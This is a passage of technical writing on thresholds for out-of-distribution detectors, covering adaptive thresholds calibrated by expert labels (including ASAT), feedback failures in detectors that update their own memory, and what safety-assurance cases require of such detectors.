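3. Every input labelled OOD enters an estimate of the false positive rate. An OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, because experts check only one in five.
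4. For each candidate threshold, the system adds a margin of error to the estimate. The margin shrinks as OOD labels accumulate.
5. The system chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5 percent. If there is none, experts continue to label everything.

With a weight w_i of 1 for a rejected OOD input and 1/p for a sampled one, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{FPR}}(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) > \lambda]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

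If experts have found 100 OOD inputs among those rejected and two among the sampled accepted ones, all at the current threshold, the estimate is 10/110, or 9.1 percent. Without the weights it would be 2.0 percent, far too low. (This is the form in *ASAT*, the 2025 successor. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased when they divide by the number of all OOD inputs so far. In use, nobody knows that number, because some accepted inputs go unchecked.)

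The margin has to hold for every candidate threshold and at every moment, because the system checks the data again after each label. An ordinary confidence interval is meant for a single check, and after thousands of checks it would probably have failed at least once. Vishwakarma and colleagues derive a wider margin that, with a chosen probability, holds at all times after enough OOD labels have come in, provided the OOD distribution stays the same.

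In tests on CIFAR-10, the adaptive threshold kept the false positive rate below 5 percent, while the fixed 95 percent threshold far exceeded that limit. The adaptive threshold also exceeded it when used without a margin of error. The tests used a smaller margin than the theorem's, with constants chosen by simulating coin tosses, so they support the method in practice more than they confirm the theorem.

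The main cost is the labelling before the detector can accept anything. In tests with artificial scores, experts labelled every input until this point:

| OOD share | Inputs labelled before the first automatic acceptance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

Each row corresponds to about 350 OOD inputs. At an OOD share of 1 percent, experts would have to label about 35,000 inputs to find that many. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the formula for the proven margin requires roughly 17,000 OOD labels, which would mean labeling about 1.7 million inputs at the same share.

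If the OOD data changes, old labels give a misleading estimate of the false positive rate. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use only the most recent OOD labels, and conclude that the data has changed when the estimate minus the margin exceeds 5 percent. The system can then send everything to experts again. With a shorter window, the system detects a change sooner, but the margin is wider, which lowers ID recall. Until the system detects the change, the false positive rate can exceed the limit.

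The experts' labels also have to be accurate. If experts mistake 2 percent of ID inputs for OOD and only 1 percent of inputs are really OOD, two thirds of the "OOD" labels are wrong. Most of the mislabeled inputs would have normal scores, so the estimate would be too high and the threshold needlessly strict. Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous, because if experts overlook the OOD inputs that look most familiar, the estimate will be too low.

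### What ASAT adds

An adaptive threshold cannot improve how the score ranks inputs, so *ASAT* also uses the human labels to train a new score, a small neural network that takes the penultimate features as input. The classifier does not change. Training rewards ID recall and penalizes accepted OOD inputs. The system retrains the score after every 100 new OOD labels at first, and less often later. It adopts a new score only if ID recall improves by more than a margin that allows for chance, and then sets the threshold as before.

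On CIFAR-10, ASAT started with the energy score and ended with more than 40 percent better ID recall than an adaptive threshold on the unchanged energy score. Both methods kept the false positive rate below 5 percent. ASAT had lower recall early on because it needs a wider margin to allow for changing scores. It also exceeded the false positive limit by more when the OOD data changed, because it had adapted to the old data.

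In a test with artificial data, 20 percent of 100,000 inputs were OOD. Experts labelled about 46,000 inputs, and ASAT reached a false positive rate of 4.2 percent with 87.4 percent ID recall, close to the best possible 89.1 percent. On the same scores, the usual 95 percent threshold would have sent about half as many inputs to experts, roughly 22,000, but with a false positive rate of 11 percent. Checking 5 percent of accepted inputs instead of 20 percent reduced ASAT's labels to about 36,000 with almost the same error rates. With a stricter false positive cap of 1 percent, ASAT accepted nothing automatically until 66,000 inputs had arrived.

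The proof for ASAT covers a variant that sets each threshold using only labels collected after the score was trained. The experiments reused the training labels, which could make the estimate too optimistic, although the measured rates stayed within the limit. *ASAT* leaves covariate shift and expert errors to future work.

### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors avoid the need for labels by treating their own decisions as correct. One type keeps a memory of inputs that it classifies as OOD. It adds a fixed share of the least familiar inputs from each batch, then gives lower scores to new inputs that resemble those in memory.

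A batch may contain no OOD inputs, but the detector still adds its least familiar ones. These are unusual ID inputs. Similar ID inputs now get lower scores, so they are more likely to enter the memory next. Balachandran found that the share of wrong additions rises in a straight line with the share of wrong entries already in the memory, ρ:

$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho, \qquad \rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

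The fraction of wrong entries in the memory settles at ρ*, where new additions are wrong as often as existing entries. The measured values were about 0.05 for a and 0.945 for b, for which the formula gives a ρ* of about 91 percent. Without feedback, b would be zero and 5 percent of the memory would be wrong.

Balachandran tested 96 combinations of networks and datasets, including images, text and documents. When OOD inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10 percent of the stream, more than 90 percent of the inputs in the memory meant for OOD inputs were ID. Updating lowered AUROC by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without updates, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. The problem was worse when OOD inputs were rare. When they came in bursts and made up 1 percent of the stream, updating harmed detection in all 96 combinations.

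The failure can be hard to notice because the updated detectors often rejected almost nothing, so a user watching the acceptance rate would have seen very few alarms. Detectors that instead collect inputs they classify as familiar lost much less, 0.026 on average.

Comparing new inputs with a fixed set of ID data, instead of with the memory, breaks the feedback. With this rule, wrong entries made up at most 11.1 percent of the memory in the standard tests. The rule prevented the damage but did not improve detection, because the detector still ranks inputs by its original score. On these features, even correct updates made little difference, since adding thousands of genuine ID examples to a detector's memory changed AUROC by less than 0.005.

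### What safety assurance asks for

Engineers write a safety case, a structured argument backed by documented evidence, to show that a system is acceptably safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how OOD detection can support one. They want developers to set measurable requirements for the detector when they specify the system, such as a false positive rate of X percent at a true positive rate of Y percent, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test. They give no standard values for X and Y, since these should follow from the particular system's hazards.

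The specification also has to define what counts as unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the system's intended operating conditions from inputs that the model never learned properly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign belongs to the first group. A rare European sign with few training images belongs to the second, and the car still has to handle it safely.

They also call for a plan for handling rejections, such as a safe fallback or a human decision, and for monitoring throughout the system's life. A threshold set once before deployment would therefore not be enough evidence by itself.

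A system can be unusable even if its two target error rates are measurable. If a car's camera system classifies ten images a second, 95 percent recall means a false alarm every two seconds on average, even on familiar roads. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require an ID recall of about 99.997 percent, and at least 36,000 independent calibration images to set the threshold. At that threshold, the detector would catch only OOD inputs that score lower than almost all ID images.
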